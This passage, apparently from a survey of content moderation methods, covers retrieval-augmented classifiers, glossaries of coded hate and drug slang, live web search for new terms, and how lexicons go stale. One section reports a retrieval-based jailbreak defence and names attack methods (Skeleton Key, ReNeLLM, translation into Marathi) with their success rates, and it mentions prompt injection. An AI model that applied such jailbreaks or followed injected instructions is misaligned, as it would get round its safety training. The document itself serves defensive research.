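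Even a library with perfect labels can mislead a classifier, because two messages can look alike and mean different things. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues at Apple, 2025) gives the example of "I don't like the black color". A classifier may match this innocent remark to a racist sentence about "black color people" and then flag the remark. The paper's system, ADRAG, is for services such as music apps, where retrieving the right example can also prevent a mistake. A request for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed" seems alarming without the information that this is a song title.

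ADRAG keeps only neighbours that are similar enough. For a message x, it retrieves

D(x) = the entries d among the K nearest to x for which sim(f(x), f(d)) ≥ 1 − ε

Here f is the embedding model, sim is the similarity of two vectors, K is the maximum number of entries and ε sets how loose a match may be. With ε = 0.15, for instance, an entry needs a similarity of at least 0.85. The classifier then gets the message followed by the retrieved entries and their labels, or the message alone if no entry qualifies.

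A strict cut-off doesn't remove the problem. Guo and colleagues counted how often a message and a neighbour with a similarity above 0.85 had opposite labels. In ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, only 1% of pairs did. The figure was 20% in two other datasets and 71% in Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. They attribute these mismatches to annotation noise and label imbalance. Another likely reason is that Dynahate's writers made small edits to many sentences to reverse their label, so a sentence's closest neighbour often has the opposite label. Evaders and ordinary users of the same coded term could unintentionally produce similar pairs.

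The team's answer was to train the classifier on misleading examples as well as good ones. They produced these in four ways:

- They had another language model rewrite entries so that they contradicted the correct label or made it unclear.
- They swapped in different embedding models and similarity measures, which retrieve different neighbours.
- They lowered the cut-off to let in loosely related entries.
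- They scrambled some characters and words in both the message and the entries.

The correct answer for each training message stayed the same whatever the neighbours said. The classifier therefore had to learn when to use an example and when to ignore it. Its training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, was

L = L(good examples) + λ × L(misleading examples)

where λ sets how much the misleading examples count. To isolate the effect, the team trained several versions on a single dataset of chatbot prompts and tested them on six datasets. The scores below are F1.

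| Version | Parameters | Average of six datasets | Dynahate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 395 million | 0.557 | 0.528 |
| Retrieval, ordinary training | 395 million | 0.563 | 0.471 |
| Retrieval, with misleading examples in training | 395 million | 0.600 | 0.516 |
| Smaller copy of the previous version | 149 million | 0.592 | 0.518 |

Retrieval with ordinary training hardly changed the average and clearly hurt performance on Dynahate. Training on misleading examples recovered most of that loss, though the classifier still did slightly better on Dynahate without retrieval. The ordinary version needed a strict cut-off of 0.85 and often retrieved nothing, while the version trained on misleading examples could use a cut-off of 0.6, which gave examples to at least 79% of the messages in every dataset. Its higher average may therefore come partly from getting more examples.

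### A small classifier with a growing library

ADRAG's final classifier is small because it has to run in real time. The team first trained the 395-million-parameter model, then trained one with 149 million parameters to reproduce its outputs. At 300 messages per second, the small model takes about 3 milliseconds per message and the library lookup adds about 2. WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, takes around 47 milliseconds.

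Across ten benchmarks, the small model reached 98.5% of WildGuard's performance. On the eight benchmarks that the team counts as outside the small model's training data, it beat GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, by 3.3%. But that lead depends on one dataset, JailJudge, where GPT-4 scored 0.211 with the prompt used for the comparison and 0.595 when the team submitted the messages directly and counted refusals. Without JailJudge, GPT-4's simple average is 0.890 and the small model's is 0.880.

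Retrieval also contributes less than these comparisons suggest. A 395-million-parameter model with no retrieval averaged 0.842 on the eight outside datasets, against 0.861 for the ADRAG model of the same size. ADRAG's library came from the training portions of the benchmark datasets, so it contained examples much like the test messages, as in the Class-RAG experiment.

For a deployed system, Guo and colleagues propose two sources of new entries. The first is real messages that users report or staff review. A message enters the library only if it has a minimum number of labels, from people or grading models, and all of them agree. The second source is a language model that reads a safety policy and a few examples, then writes new messages of the same kind to cover threats that haven't yet appeared. Each entry carries metadata, such as its source, the time it was added and a confidence score,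 which would let a defender find and remove old or doubtful entries.

Requiring full agreement should keep out many bad labels, but it will also exclude messages that reviewers disagree about, which are common with coded language. A language model can write synthetic examples of new requests about a known danger, but it can't be relied on to invent the word that evaders will use next month. The experiments didn't test how well either source keeps the library current, since the benchmarks don't change over time.

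### The same precedents can help one model and hurt another

Apple's results suggest that a classifier has to learn how to use examples. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two ready-made systems, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* and found that they responded very differently. Both systems read ordinary text, including rules and examples, but return a choice or a probability instead of writing out an answer.

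In the main comparison, each system estimated the probability that a post was offensive or unsafe, first from the post alone and then with its five nearest labelled posts (precedents). The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. OLID consists of tweets, HateXplain of social media posts, and ModerationBench of Bluesky posts with images replaced by text descriptions.

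| System and input | OLID | HateXplain | ModerationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, post only | 0.789 | 0.749 | 0.902 |
| Jev, with precedents | 0.816 | 0.755 | 0.940 |
| Laya, post only | 0.800 | 0.604 | 0.658 |
| Laya, with precedents | 0.702 | 0.515 | 0.723 |

Precedents helped Jev on all three datasets, though only slightly on HateXplain. They helped Laya on ModerationBench but hurt it on OLID and HateXplain, and its performance on HateXplain was close to chance. Laya was slightly better than Jev on OLID without precedents, so a defender who chose Laya for that reason and then added retrieval would have ended up with the worse system.

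Adding precedents mainly made Laya flag more posts. The share it labelled offensive rose from 34% to 74% on OLID and from 61% to 97% on HateXplain. Its F1 on HateXplain rose from 57.3% to 59.3% because flagging nearly everything catches nearly all the harmful posts. A defender who tracked only F1 or recall would have counted this as an improvement, even though accuracy fell from 56% to 43%.

On ModerationBench, Laya ranked posts better with precedents, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 51% because it flagged too many posts. A higher threshold might correct that, but it couldn't fix the results on OLID, where the ranking got worse.

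Mazzoni and Failla also had the systems name the rule that a post broke. On sentences labelled under Facebook's 41 hate speech policies, Jev gave exactly the right answer 29% of the time with the written policies alone and 52% with precedents added. On comments from six Reddit communities, Jev rose from 53% to 65%, while Laya fell from 38% to 37%. Jev still scored 53% on the Facebook sentences when the researchers replaced the policy names on its precedents with meaningless codes and removed the written policies. Precedents can evidently convey how a platform sorts cases without any explanation of the rules. As in the earlier experiments, the precedents came from the same datasets as the test posts.

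It is less clear whether examples work better than a good written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModerationBench and compares the two approaches using general-purpose models that can read both text and images. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with its best set of examples. Only about 27 of those posts were unsafe, too few for the difference to be meaningful. Examples also made open-weight models more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost and time for the commercial ones.

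The team tried random examples, examples chosen as typical of each kind of violation, and the examples nearest to each post. On random posts, the typical examples worked better than the nearest ones. That makes sense for a stable policy, where a handful of typical cases can show what each rule means. It probably wouldn't hold for new coded terms, because no short, fixed set of examples could cover hundreds of terms, and classifying a message that uses one requires an example containing that term.

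### Letting the examples decide

Some systems classify posts directly from the retrieved examples, without a language model making the final decision. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CaseLaw, from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. CaseLaw first uses a trained model to condense each post into its topic, its main claim and six to eight suspicious passages, quoted verbatim. It then embeds this summary and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.

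Each case votes for its label only if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that case. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. In the invented example at the start, the defender could give the microphone request a threshold of 0.90. Its similarity to the message about unaliving is 0.84, so it would not vote on that message. Lu and colleagues set each threshold by checking how many violating posts and how many safe ones the case would catch. Cases with only implicit signs of harm tend to need higher thresholds, so that they match only very similar posts.

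The team tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change gave 10,000 of them a different label, and the team adapted by editing the case library without changing the models. Precision was as high as 86.8% and recall as high as 90.1%, depending on the risk level and the policy.

If none of the 16 cases reaches its threshold, CaseLaw sends the post to a person. This helps with unfamiliar content but won't catch every new coded term. A post that uses "accountant" in its coded sense could closely match several innocent posts about accountants, whose votes would clear it without human review. The model that picks out suspicious passages also stays fixed, so it may leave out a word that became suspicious only recently.

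Roblox, the gaming platform, uses nearest neighbours to assess a series of messages rather than a single one. Its system, Sentinel, looks for early signs of child grooming, in which each message may look friendly and offenders often use coded language. Roblox (2025) explains that Sentinel compares every chat message with two indexes. One contains ordinary chat from users with long, clean records, which gives the system examples of Roblox slang. The other contains 13,000 examples from conversations moderators had removed for endangering children. A message closer to the second index gets a higher risk score, and Sentinel ignores messages that don't resemble either.

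"Where are you from?" matches the harmful index, but children often ask each other that, so one match isn't enough to justify an alert. Sentinel measures the skewness of a user's scores, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. Suppose two users each send 20 messages with an average score of 0.05. One has ten messages at 0.04 and ten at 0.06, which gives a skewness of 0. The other has 19 messages at 0 and one at 1, for a skewness of about 4.1. The second user therefore stands out by skewness, despite having the same average as the first. Using skewness also avoids penalising people for chatting a lot.

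Trained analysts review the users that Sentinel flags, and their decisions supply new examples for the indexes. Roblox says the system helped it submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. Sentinel's proactive detection accounted for 35% of the cases Roblox found in that period. These figures are better evidence of practical use than any benchmark, because the offenders were real and some were trying to get around the filters. But they don't show how many offenders Sentinel missed or how many innocent users it flagged. Roblox has published the code, and ROOST, a project for open-source safety tools, has added Sentinel to its collection of models.

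### Giving the examples to the chatbot

A defender can also give retrieved examples to the chatbot it wants to protect, without a separate classifier. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. Each entry in their library pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Before the chatbot answers a prompt, the software adds the four most similar pairs to it.

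The library started with 50,000 plain harmful requests. To simulate the discovery of new attacks, the team added 100 examples of each of three known jailbreak methods. They then tested three small open models on 100 other prompts made with each method. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | Same few refusals every time | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
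| Translating the request into Marathi | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Skeleton Key, which asks the model to relax its rules | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task | 58% | 20% | 10% |

Retrieval did better than a fixed set of refusals in each case, by the widest margin against Skeleton Key. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, just 8 to 16 examples were enough for the search to retrieve the right kind nearly every time, even from the largest library. But jailbreaks made from one template are easy to match because they share a lot of text, while messages that share only a coded word have much less in common.

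The defence slowed the chatbots down, raising the total time on a general-knowledge test from 49 to 81 seconds. The embedding model also needed 29 gigabytes of GPU memory, almost as much as the chatbot. Average scores on tests of coding, maths and general knowledge hardly fell, which the team takes to mean that the defence is harmless to ordinary users. But few questions in these tests resemble harmful requests. A better check would use innocent prompts that resemble entries in the library, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, because they are the most likely to retrieve four refusals.

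## Supplying the meaning of a term: glossaries and live search

The defender can also tell the classifier what a term means, rather than leave it to infer the meaning from a labelled example. On some French forums, users write "Suédois" (Swedes) as a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxicity detection in French, cites a post that called something "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes", which GPT-4o-mini explained as a comparison of prices. A human reviewer who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake, and a one-line definition could have helped either.

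The three main ways to supply definitions are to put a whole glossary in the classifier's prompt, to look up only the terms that appear in a message, and to let the classifier search the web before it decides. How much these methods help depends on what the model has already learned.

### What models can decode unaided

Early tests used dog whistles, phrases that sound innocent to most people but have a second meaning for an in-group. In 2023, Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues built a glossary of them and found that a language model explained the hidden meanings better if the prompt first defined "dog whistle". *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) drew on a glossary of 340 English dog whistles from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-3.5 correctly named the dog whistle in a sentence and its meaning only about a quarter of the time. Models have since improved so much that these results are mainly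 of historical interest.

*IYKYK* is a larger study of extremist cryptolects, in-group languages that exclude or mislead outsiders. It covers two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynistic Incels. Sociologists who specialise in these groups judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and seven language models then tried to reproduce their judgments. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Incels users build many words from a few stock parts, such as "-maxx", which makes the words easy to spot. Without those compounds, the best F1 on Incels was 71.0%.

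Explaining a term is harder than recognising that it belongs to a group. When the prompt contained only the word and a general definition of in-group language, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms. The team suspects that one cause of the errors is the common practice of removing toxic text from training data. This helps stop models from producing such text, but it also leaves them less able to define its vocabulary.

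### A glossary in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to add the definitions to a written policy in the model's prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of moderation "policy-as-prompt". OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a prompt with four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few borderline examples. To add a coded term, the defender edits the definitions, and the model can use the new definition on the next message.

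A prompt can hold only a limited number of glossary entries, however. The guide gives 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the best length for a policy, though the model can still give reasonable results at around 10,000. If each entry takes 50 tokens, a 600-token prompt holds 12 entries and a 10,000-token prompt holds 200, with no space left for the rules in either case. OpenAI also found that each additional policy in the prompt makes the model slightly less accurate. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of custom safety policies, gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it judged messages rule by rule than when it applied a full policy at once.

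A long glossary also takes a lot of computing power, because the model has to process it for every message, including the great majority that contain none of the terms. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. The company reduces the load by putting small classifiers in front of its reasoning model. But a small classifier that has never been trained on "unalive" may discard a message containing the word before it reaches the model with the glossary. A defender could avoid this by also passing on any message that contains a listed term.

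The results can depend on how the defender words and formats the prompt. Palla and colleagues cite studies in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing only capital letters and spacing, noticeably changed a model's performance. A badly worded definition affects every message to which it applies, whereas one badly labelled example in a large training set has little influence. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds the problem of prompt injection, in which a user's message contains instructions meant for the model, and concludes that policy-as-prompt is not stable enough on its own. Some developers now train models specifically to follow a supplied policy. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists Mistral's Shieldstral as an example besides gpt-oss-safeguard.

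Definitions can make a classifier better or worse. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on short incident reports, with and without definitions of antisemitism and its various forms. Definitions raised GPT-4o's F1 for identifying types of hateful rhetoric from 56% to 67%, but didn't help it identify types of action, such as assault. They also lowered the share of ADL's recorded incidents that GPT-4o recognised as antisemitic from 98% to 91%. For Llama 3.2, a very small model with 3 billion parameters, definitions raised the false positive rate on invented stories about harmless events, such as a Jewish folk dance class, from 1.6% to 13.4%.

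These were definitions of broad categories, and both models are old. The results still suggest that a defender should also test each glossary change on innocent messages, especially if the classifier is small.

### Looking up only the terms in a message

If the software finds the listed terms first, the prompt needs to contain only their definitions. *Explain the Flag* describes such a system, using vocabularies of 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek terms from Wiktionary. It works as follows:

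1. The software reduces each word in the message to its dictionary form, so that a plural matches a singular entry, and looks for terms in the vocabulary.
2. It gives a language model the message and a description of each matching term, covering both offensive and innocent meanings. The Greek word for "sister", for instance, can also mean "nun" or serve as a slur for gay men.
3. The model decides which meaning the writer intended.
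4. Separately, the model judges the message without the vocabulary, and the system flags the message if either check finds hate speech.

The team tested the system on 1,600 tweets labelled by volunteers from organisations working on online safety and related issues. The table compares the F1 scores of the full system with those of the check without the vocabulary.

| Language and model | Without the vocabulary | Full system |
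|---|---|---|
| English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| English, small Llama-based model | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| French, small Llama-based model | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Greek, small Llama-based model | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The small model gained most in French, where its recall rose from 53% to 73% with almost no loss of precision. In English it caught slightly more hate speech but also flagged more innocent tweets, so its F1 didn't change. Some of the gains may come from checking each tweet twice. Telling the model to look for derogatory terms without giving it the vocabulary helped a little, but not as much as the full system.

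The test probably understates how useful definitions are for new terms. Most slurs in ordinary tweets are common ones that the models have already learned, and the vocabulary check alone caught only about a third of the hateful tweets. The team argues, plausibly, that the vocabulary matters more for rare or recent terms, but it didn't test such terms separately. Gemma's success at identifying Reddit slang with glossary definitions supports the argument somewhat, as do similar results with opioid slang. Chance and Chang found that definitions help less with reclaimed slurs.

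Looking up terms this way adds little computation, because text matching needs very little and the model reads a definition only when a term matches. But it misses spellings that the vocabulary doesn't cover, and it can't help with a term that has no entry.

### Searching at the moment of decision

A web search can supply a meaning the defender has never recorded, if someone has explained the term online. The table compares the three approaches.

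| | Glossary in the prompt | Definition looked up on demand | Live web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | The model reads the whole glossary | A text match, plus a short definition if a term matches | A query and a page of results, if the model decides to search |
| Added delay | Grows with the glossary | Very small | The search engine's response time, plus time to read the results |
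| When a new term becomes usable | When the defender edits the prompt | When the defender adds an entry | When pages explaining it rank high enough |
| Who controls the source | The defender | The defender | The search engine and whoever writes the pages |

With live search, the classifier doesn't have to wait for the defender to update a glossary, but the defender loses much of their control. A misleading page could change a decision, and the same message could get a different label next week because the search results have changed. Each query also sends part of a user's message to another company.

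A defender can avoid some of these problems by searching in advance. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a program that researches a topic on the web and drafts a moderation policy from what it finds. Replacing a simpler prompt with the drafted policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another. People can review the policy before the classifier uses it, but it won't contain terms that appear after it is drafted.

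### How SeTox learned to search

*New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of live search. Its system, SeTox, detects Chinese neologisms that look harmless but have a toxic meaning. Some are old words with a new sense, such as "Android" for a person of supposedly low status, in contrast to people who own Apple phones. Others are new phrases, such as "country girl", an insult aimed at feminists.

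The team first built a lexicon of 974 such terms:

1. It gathered candidates from three websites that explain internet slang, from existing datasets of toxic Chinese text, and from comments on contentious topics on the social network Weibo. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, picked out suspicious expressions in the Weibo comments.
2. It searched Google for each candidate and gave the top nine results to a larger model, Qwen3-Max. The candidate stayed only if Qwen3-Max concluded from the results that people use it in a harmful way.
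3. Qwen3-Max wrote an entry for each remaining term, with its conventional and current meanings, its origin, an account of how the meaning changed and an example sentence.
4. Annotators checked the entries, corrected mistakes and discussed disputed terms together. Different annotators then checked each entry again.

The second step is meant to keep out terms whose harmful meaning isn't widely established. "Harmful" covers insults, sexual content, crime, immoral behaviour and "sensitive topics". For the last category, the instructions give examples such as "river crab", a pun Chinese internet users make about censorship. A platform that permits political criticism would have to leave such terms out.

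The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,595 sentences. Of these, 484 used a harmful term from the lexicon and 511 used a harmless neologism, such as "yyds", which means "forever the best". Each of these 995 examples included a search for the term, the results, the correct label and an explanation based on the results. The other 600 sentences were plainly safe or unsafe and came with only a label and an explanation. The model could therefore learn to search only when a sentence contained an unfamiliar or oddly used expression. Including harmless neologisms should also have kept it from treating every new word as toxic.

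The training loss adds the errors on the two kinds of sentence:

L = L_neo(s, Y | t, R) + L_gen(s, Y)

Here s is the sentence, Y is the label with its explanation, t is the search term and R is the text of the results. The loss counts only the text the model writes, so the model learns to choose a search term and use the results, but not to reproduce the web pages.

### The 624-sentence test

The test contained 490 harmful and 134 harmless sentences, all with neologisms. The 484 harmful training sentences and 490 harmful test sentences add up to 974, the number of terms in the lexicon, so probably none of the test terms appeared in training. Cui and colleagues had also asked the untrained Qwen2.5-7B to explain each term, and people judged whether it gave the new meaning. The table shows the share of harmful sentences that each system detected, first overall and then by whether the untrained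 model could explain the term.

| System | All harmful sentences | Base model knew the term | Base model didn't know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 5.9% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-Max, no search | 85.8% | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| SeTox trained without search | 87.6% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no search | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| SeTox | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |

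Judging from the published scores, SeTox wrongly flagged only about two of the 134 harmless sentences in its test. But harmful sentences made up 79% of the test, and they are far rarer on a real platform. If 100 out of 10,000 messages with neologisms were harmful, SeTox would correctly flag 93 messages and wrongly flag about 150 at the same error rates. The estimate of wrong flags is very rough because it is based on only about two errors.

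SeTox sometimes failed because it searched for the wrong words. Its query contained the right term 91% of the time and matched it exactly 75% of the time. In other cases, it found the correct meaning but misclassified the sentence. For instance, it identified "little fairy" as an insult but labelled the sentence safe because of the playful wording around the term.

### How much of the gain came from search

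Most of SeTox's improvement over the base model came from training. The version trained without search detected 87.6% of the harmful sentences, compared with 62.1% for the base model, and search added five points. For terms outside the base model's knowledge, training raised detection from 52.4% to 85.2%, and search raised it to 94.1%.

Training helped a lot even with terms that weren't in the training data. Cui and colleagues point out that the explanations in that data came from search results, so the model could learn how such terms tend to acquire toxic meanings. It could also learn to distrust odd expressions. In one test sentence, someone used "ice deep underground", which sounds like "mentally ill" in Chinese. The version without search correctly called the sentence unsafe, but explained the phrase as an insult for an emotionally cold person. The model may also have learned the style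 of the harmful sentences, since Qwen3-Max wrote them for both training and testing. Qwen3-Max was told to make the term the only harmful part of each sentence, which makes the test sentences neater than real posts.

The selection of terms favours search as well. A term entered the lexicon only if Google's first results already showed its harmful meaning, and SeTox then used Google to look it up. The test therefore shows that SeTox can find and apply a documented meaning, but it gives little evidence about codes that nobody has explained online. A search for such a code may return only the innocent sense, just as a search for "accountant" would mostly return pages about accounting. Those results may make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

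SeTox detected about five more of the 490 harmful sentences than Gemini 3 Flash, which is too few to show that it is better. Gemini didn't search, yet it detected 91.5% of the sentences with terms that the older Qwen model couldn't explain. It had probably learned many of these terms from the same kinds of web pages that SeTox retrieved. If so, search gives an older or smaller model knowledge that newer models acquire in training, and the advantage of searching for any particular term shrinks with each new generation of models.

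Search could still help newer models, because they can't have learned a term that appeared after their training data ends, and the test didn't group terms by when they appeared. Qwen3-Max also missed 14% of the harmful sentences, even though it had written them itself with the definitions in front of it. This suggests that the definitions contained something it hadn't learned or didn't recall. Cui and colleagues didn't run the most informative comparison, which would be Gemini with and without search on terms coined after its training. They also give no figures for the cost or delay of searching. For now, the clearest practical benefit is that a 7-billion-parameter model, which is much cheaper to run, can match a stronger one on documented terms.

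Newer models also handle some kinds of Chinese coded language worse than others. Firoozfar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews, about half of which contained codes. It found only 12% of the coded expressions, or 36% when the prompt described how people form them. Many of these codes may have no explanation online, so search might not help much either.

### When no definition exists

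A defender who can't find a term's definition can try to derive one from posts that use it. *IYKYK* tested this by giving Llama 3.3 ten posts containing the term, along with fuller instructions that included the forum's name and ideology. Experts judged 90.3% of its definitions of Incels terms correct, about twice the share it got right with only the term and a general definition of in-group language. For Stormfront terms, 73.5% were correct with ten posts, and most of the improvement came from the first post.

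The team suggests that Stormfront's terms are harder because many are acronyms or symbols. One post, for example, ends with "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". The context doesn't reveal this, and Llama 3.3 wrongly expanded the acronym as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". This mistake may hardly matter for moderation, since a classifier mainly needs to link the acronym to the Ku Klux Klan.

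A more serious problem arises when the posts illustrate the wrong sense. The word "apache" refers to a transphobic meme on these forums, but all ten posts the model received for it were about actual helicopters. The team thinks more posts might help. But when a common word is rarely used as code, even a large random sample could consist almost entirely of innocent uses, so someone who already suspects the code would have to choose the posts.

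## How knowledge goes stale, and automatic updating

An entry can be accurate when the defender adds it and misleading two years later. An entry calling "goyslop" antisemitic would have been fair in 2023, before the word became a common complaint about processed food. If nobody updates the list, the classifier will treat more and more innocent posts as suspicious and miss the terms that forums have coined since.

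### Old entries with new meanings

Outdated entries are easy to overlook because they still match many messages. *HALTT* traces 19 English words that gained a hostile sense and kept their innocent one. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the paper's archive of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and 1,923 times in its collection of recent online posts, where it may refer to snow or be an insult. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory, but the team attributes this shared direction to its sources, since old newspapers rarely printed slurs. Words also move the other way, when people abandon a slur or the targeted community reclaims it.

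One run of a language model with one prompt would be close to useless for finding which entries in a list have changed, judging by a similar attempt in *HALTT*. *HALTT* asked two Gemini 3 models to judge 522 words, first as a linguist of the early 20th century and then as a modern one, and counted a word as shifted if the two verdicts differed. Any two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words they picked, and runs of different models agreed on about 5%. *HALTT* had to pool ten runs per model, keep the 23 words that both models had picked at least once, and then read definitions and sample texts, which ruled out four of them.

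Newer training data may not solve the problem either. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested GPT-4o, whose training data runs to October 2023, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 posts to 0.60 for 2022 posts. They attribute the drop to older word senses dominating the training data.

Most of that fall probably occurred because a smaller share of the 2022 posts were hateful. One model in the test labelled every post as not hateful, and its scores imply that about 50% of the 2017 posts were hateful but only 29% of the 2022 posts. F1 drops when harmful posts become rarer, even if the classifier is as good as before. With unchanged error rates, GPT-4o's score would still have fallen to about 0.63, so changes in language could account for only a small part of the decline.

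### What a delay costs

A simple model illustrates how much the update lag matters, though its numbers don't come from data. Suppose that people use each coded term at a steady rate until they drop it, and that terms' lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean L. A term still in use is then equally likely to be dropped on any given day, however old it is. The defender's entry for a term becomes usable D days after the term's first use.

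A term survives to day D with probability exp(−D/L). If it does, people will use it for another L days on average, because its age makes no difference. The expected use after the entry arrives is therefore L × exp(−D/L) days' worth, out of L days' worth in total:

share of use covered = L × exp(−D/L) / L = exp(−D/L)

| Mean lifetime of a term | Lag of 1 day | Lag of 7 days | Lag of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
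| 7 days | 87% | 37% | 1% |
| 30 days | 97% | 79% | 37% |
| 365 days | 99.7% | 98% | 92% |

Coverage depends only on the ratio of the defender's lag to a term's lifetime. To cover 90% of use, the defender needs a lag of about a tenth of the mean lifetime, or three days if terms last a month. For a word like "unalive", which people have used for years, a month's delay would miss little of the use.

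Real terms don't follow either assumption closely. *Making "fetch" happen* (2018), a study of nonstandard words, found that the words that eventually declined grew to a peak and then faded gradually. When use follows that pattern, an early delay misses less of it. If use rises evenly for 30 days and then falls evenly for 30 more, an entry added on day 7 covers 97% of it, compared with 88% if use had been steady over the same 60 days. But a defender who notices the term only at its peak has already missed half of its use.

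Lifetimes also vary widely. *#Bigbirds Never Die* (2013) sorted new hashtags into two classes. Half of the less successful class died out within two hours, while half of the more successful class lasted more than 2.5 days. When lifetimes are mixed like this, the formula underestimates the share of total use covered, because long-lived terms account for most use. Suppose half of all terms last 3 days on average and half last 57, so the mean is still 30 days. A seven-day lag then covers 85% of use instead of 79%, and a 30-day lag covers 56% instead of 37%. The three-day terms are mostly gone before a weekly update, so writing entries for them achieves little.

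The model also assumes that how long a term lasts doesn't depend on what the defender does, although evaders may drop a term once it is listed. And it counts a use as covered as soon as an entry exists, even if the classifier then gets it wrong.

### Replacing the slang overnight

In the model, a message counts as missed if its term has no entry, but a capable classifier can sometimes work out the meaning from the rest of the message. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* measured how often. The Stanford researchers compared four language models (GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) with six lexicons of drug terms, one from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and five from earlier research (RedMed, Sarker, Graves, Yang and Chary).

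The first test used tweets from September 2022 that contained an ambiguous word. "Fenty" can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, and only about 7% of the 492 tweets containing it concerned opioids. "Smack" can mean heroin or a blow, and only 28 of the 5,895 tweets containing it concerned opioids. Flagging every tweet with the word, as a blocklist would, gave an F1 of 0.126 for "fenty" and 0.009 for "smack". The language models scored between 0.824 and 0.972 on "fenty" and between 0.540 and 0.862 on "smack".

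For the second test, the team took tweets from users in New York and California without filtering them by keyword. The models found between 69% and 97% of the opioid-related tweets, and the lexicons between 5% and 39%. New slang did not cause all of the lexicons' omissions. The DEA and Yang lexicons missed a tweet about "illicit fentanyl" and "the opioid epidemic" because neither contains the word "fentanyl" or "opioid". But four of the lexicons were more precise than any of the models. The models' measured recall is probably too high, since the researchers hand-labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged but only a sample of those it had not.

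The third test imitated new slang. The team collected 80 tweets that used one of eight slang terms for an opioid and 80 that used the same terms in innocent senses. They replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon because these names, like new slang, are often blends or slight alterations of existing words. The DEA lexicon's recall fell from 0.95 to 0.10 (the paper also gives the starting value as 1.00). Every language model kept a recall above 0.50, and the average was 0.59. At least 92% of the tweets each model flagged were flagged correctly.

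The lexicon's score was bound to collapse, since a list can't match a string it doesn't contain. Its original score was also unimpressive, because it had flagged nearly every tweet containing the slang terms, including harmless ones, so half of its flags were wrong. RedMed leaves out the ambiguous terms and found nothing before or after the change.

The models' result is more informative, although it's unclear whether the test was too hard or too easy. The models know the Pokémon names, which could have misled them in a way that invented words wouldn't. But the rest of each tweet stayed the same, and a person had already been able to tell from that text that the tweet was about opioids. Evaders who also disguised the context would be harder to catch. The prompt also specified opioid use, whereas a platform has to look for many kinds of harm at once.

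A model that misses 41% of the messages with a new term could still help a defender discover the term, though it isn't good enough to be the only filter. The team points out that a few correctly identified examples may be enough for someone to recognise the new word and add it to a lexicon. If the model caught each message independently with probability 0.59, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of the first five. Real misses aren't independent, because a model that misses one message tends to miss others that use the term in the same way. Even so, the first detection could come long before a user report.

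### Retraining from a handful of cases

A defender can also put the new cases into the classifier itself by retraining it, and developers have automated much of this work. Most of the research concerns jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the observation that people had broken some of the best published defences within hours. They proposed to fix each new jailbreak quickly instead of trying to build a classifier that resists them all:

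1. The defender notices a few successful jailbreaks after the fact.
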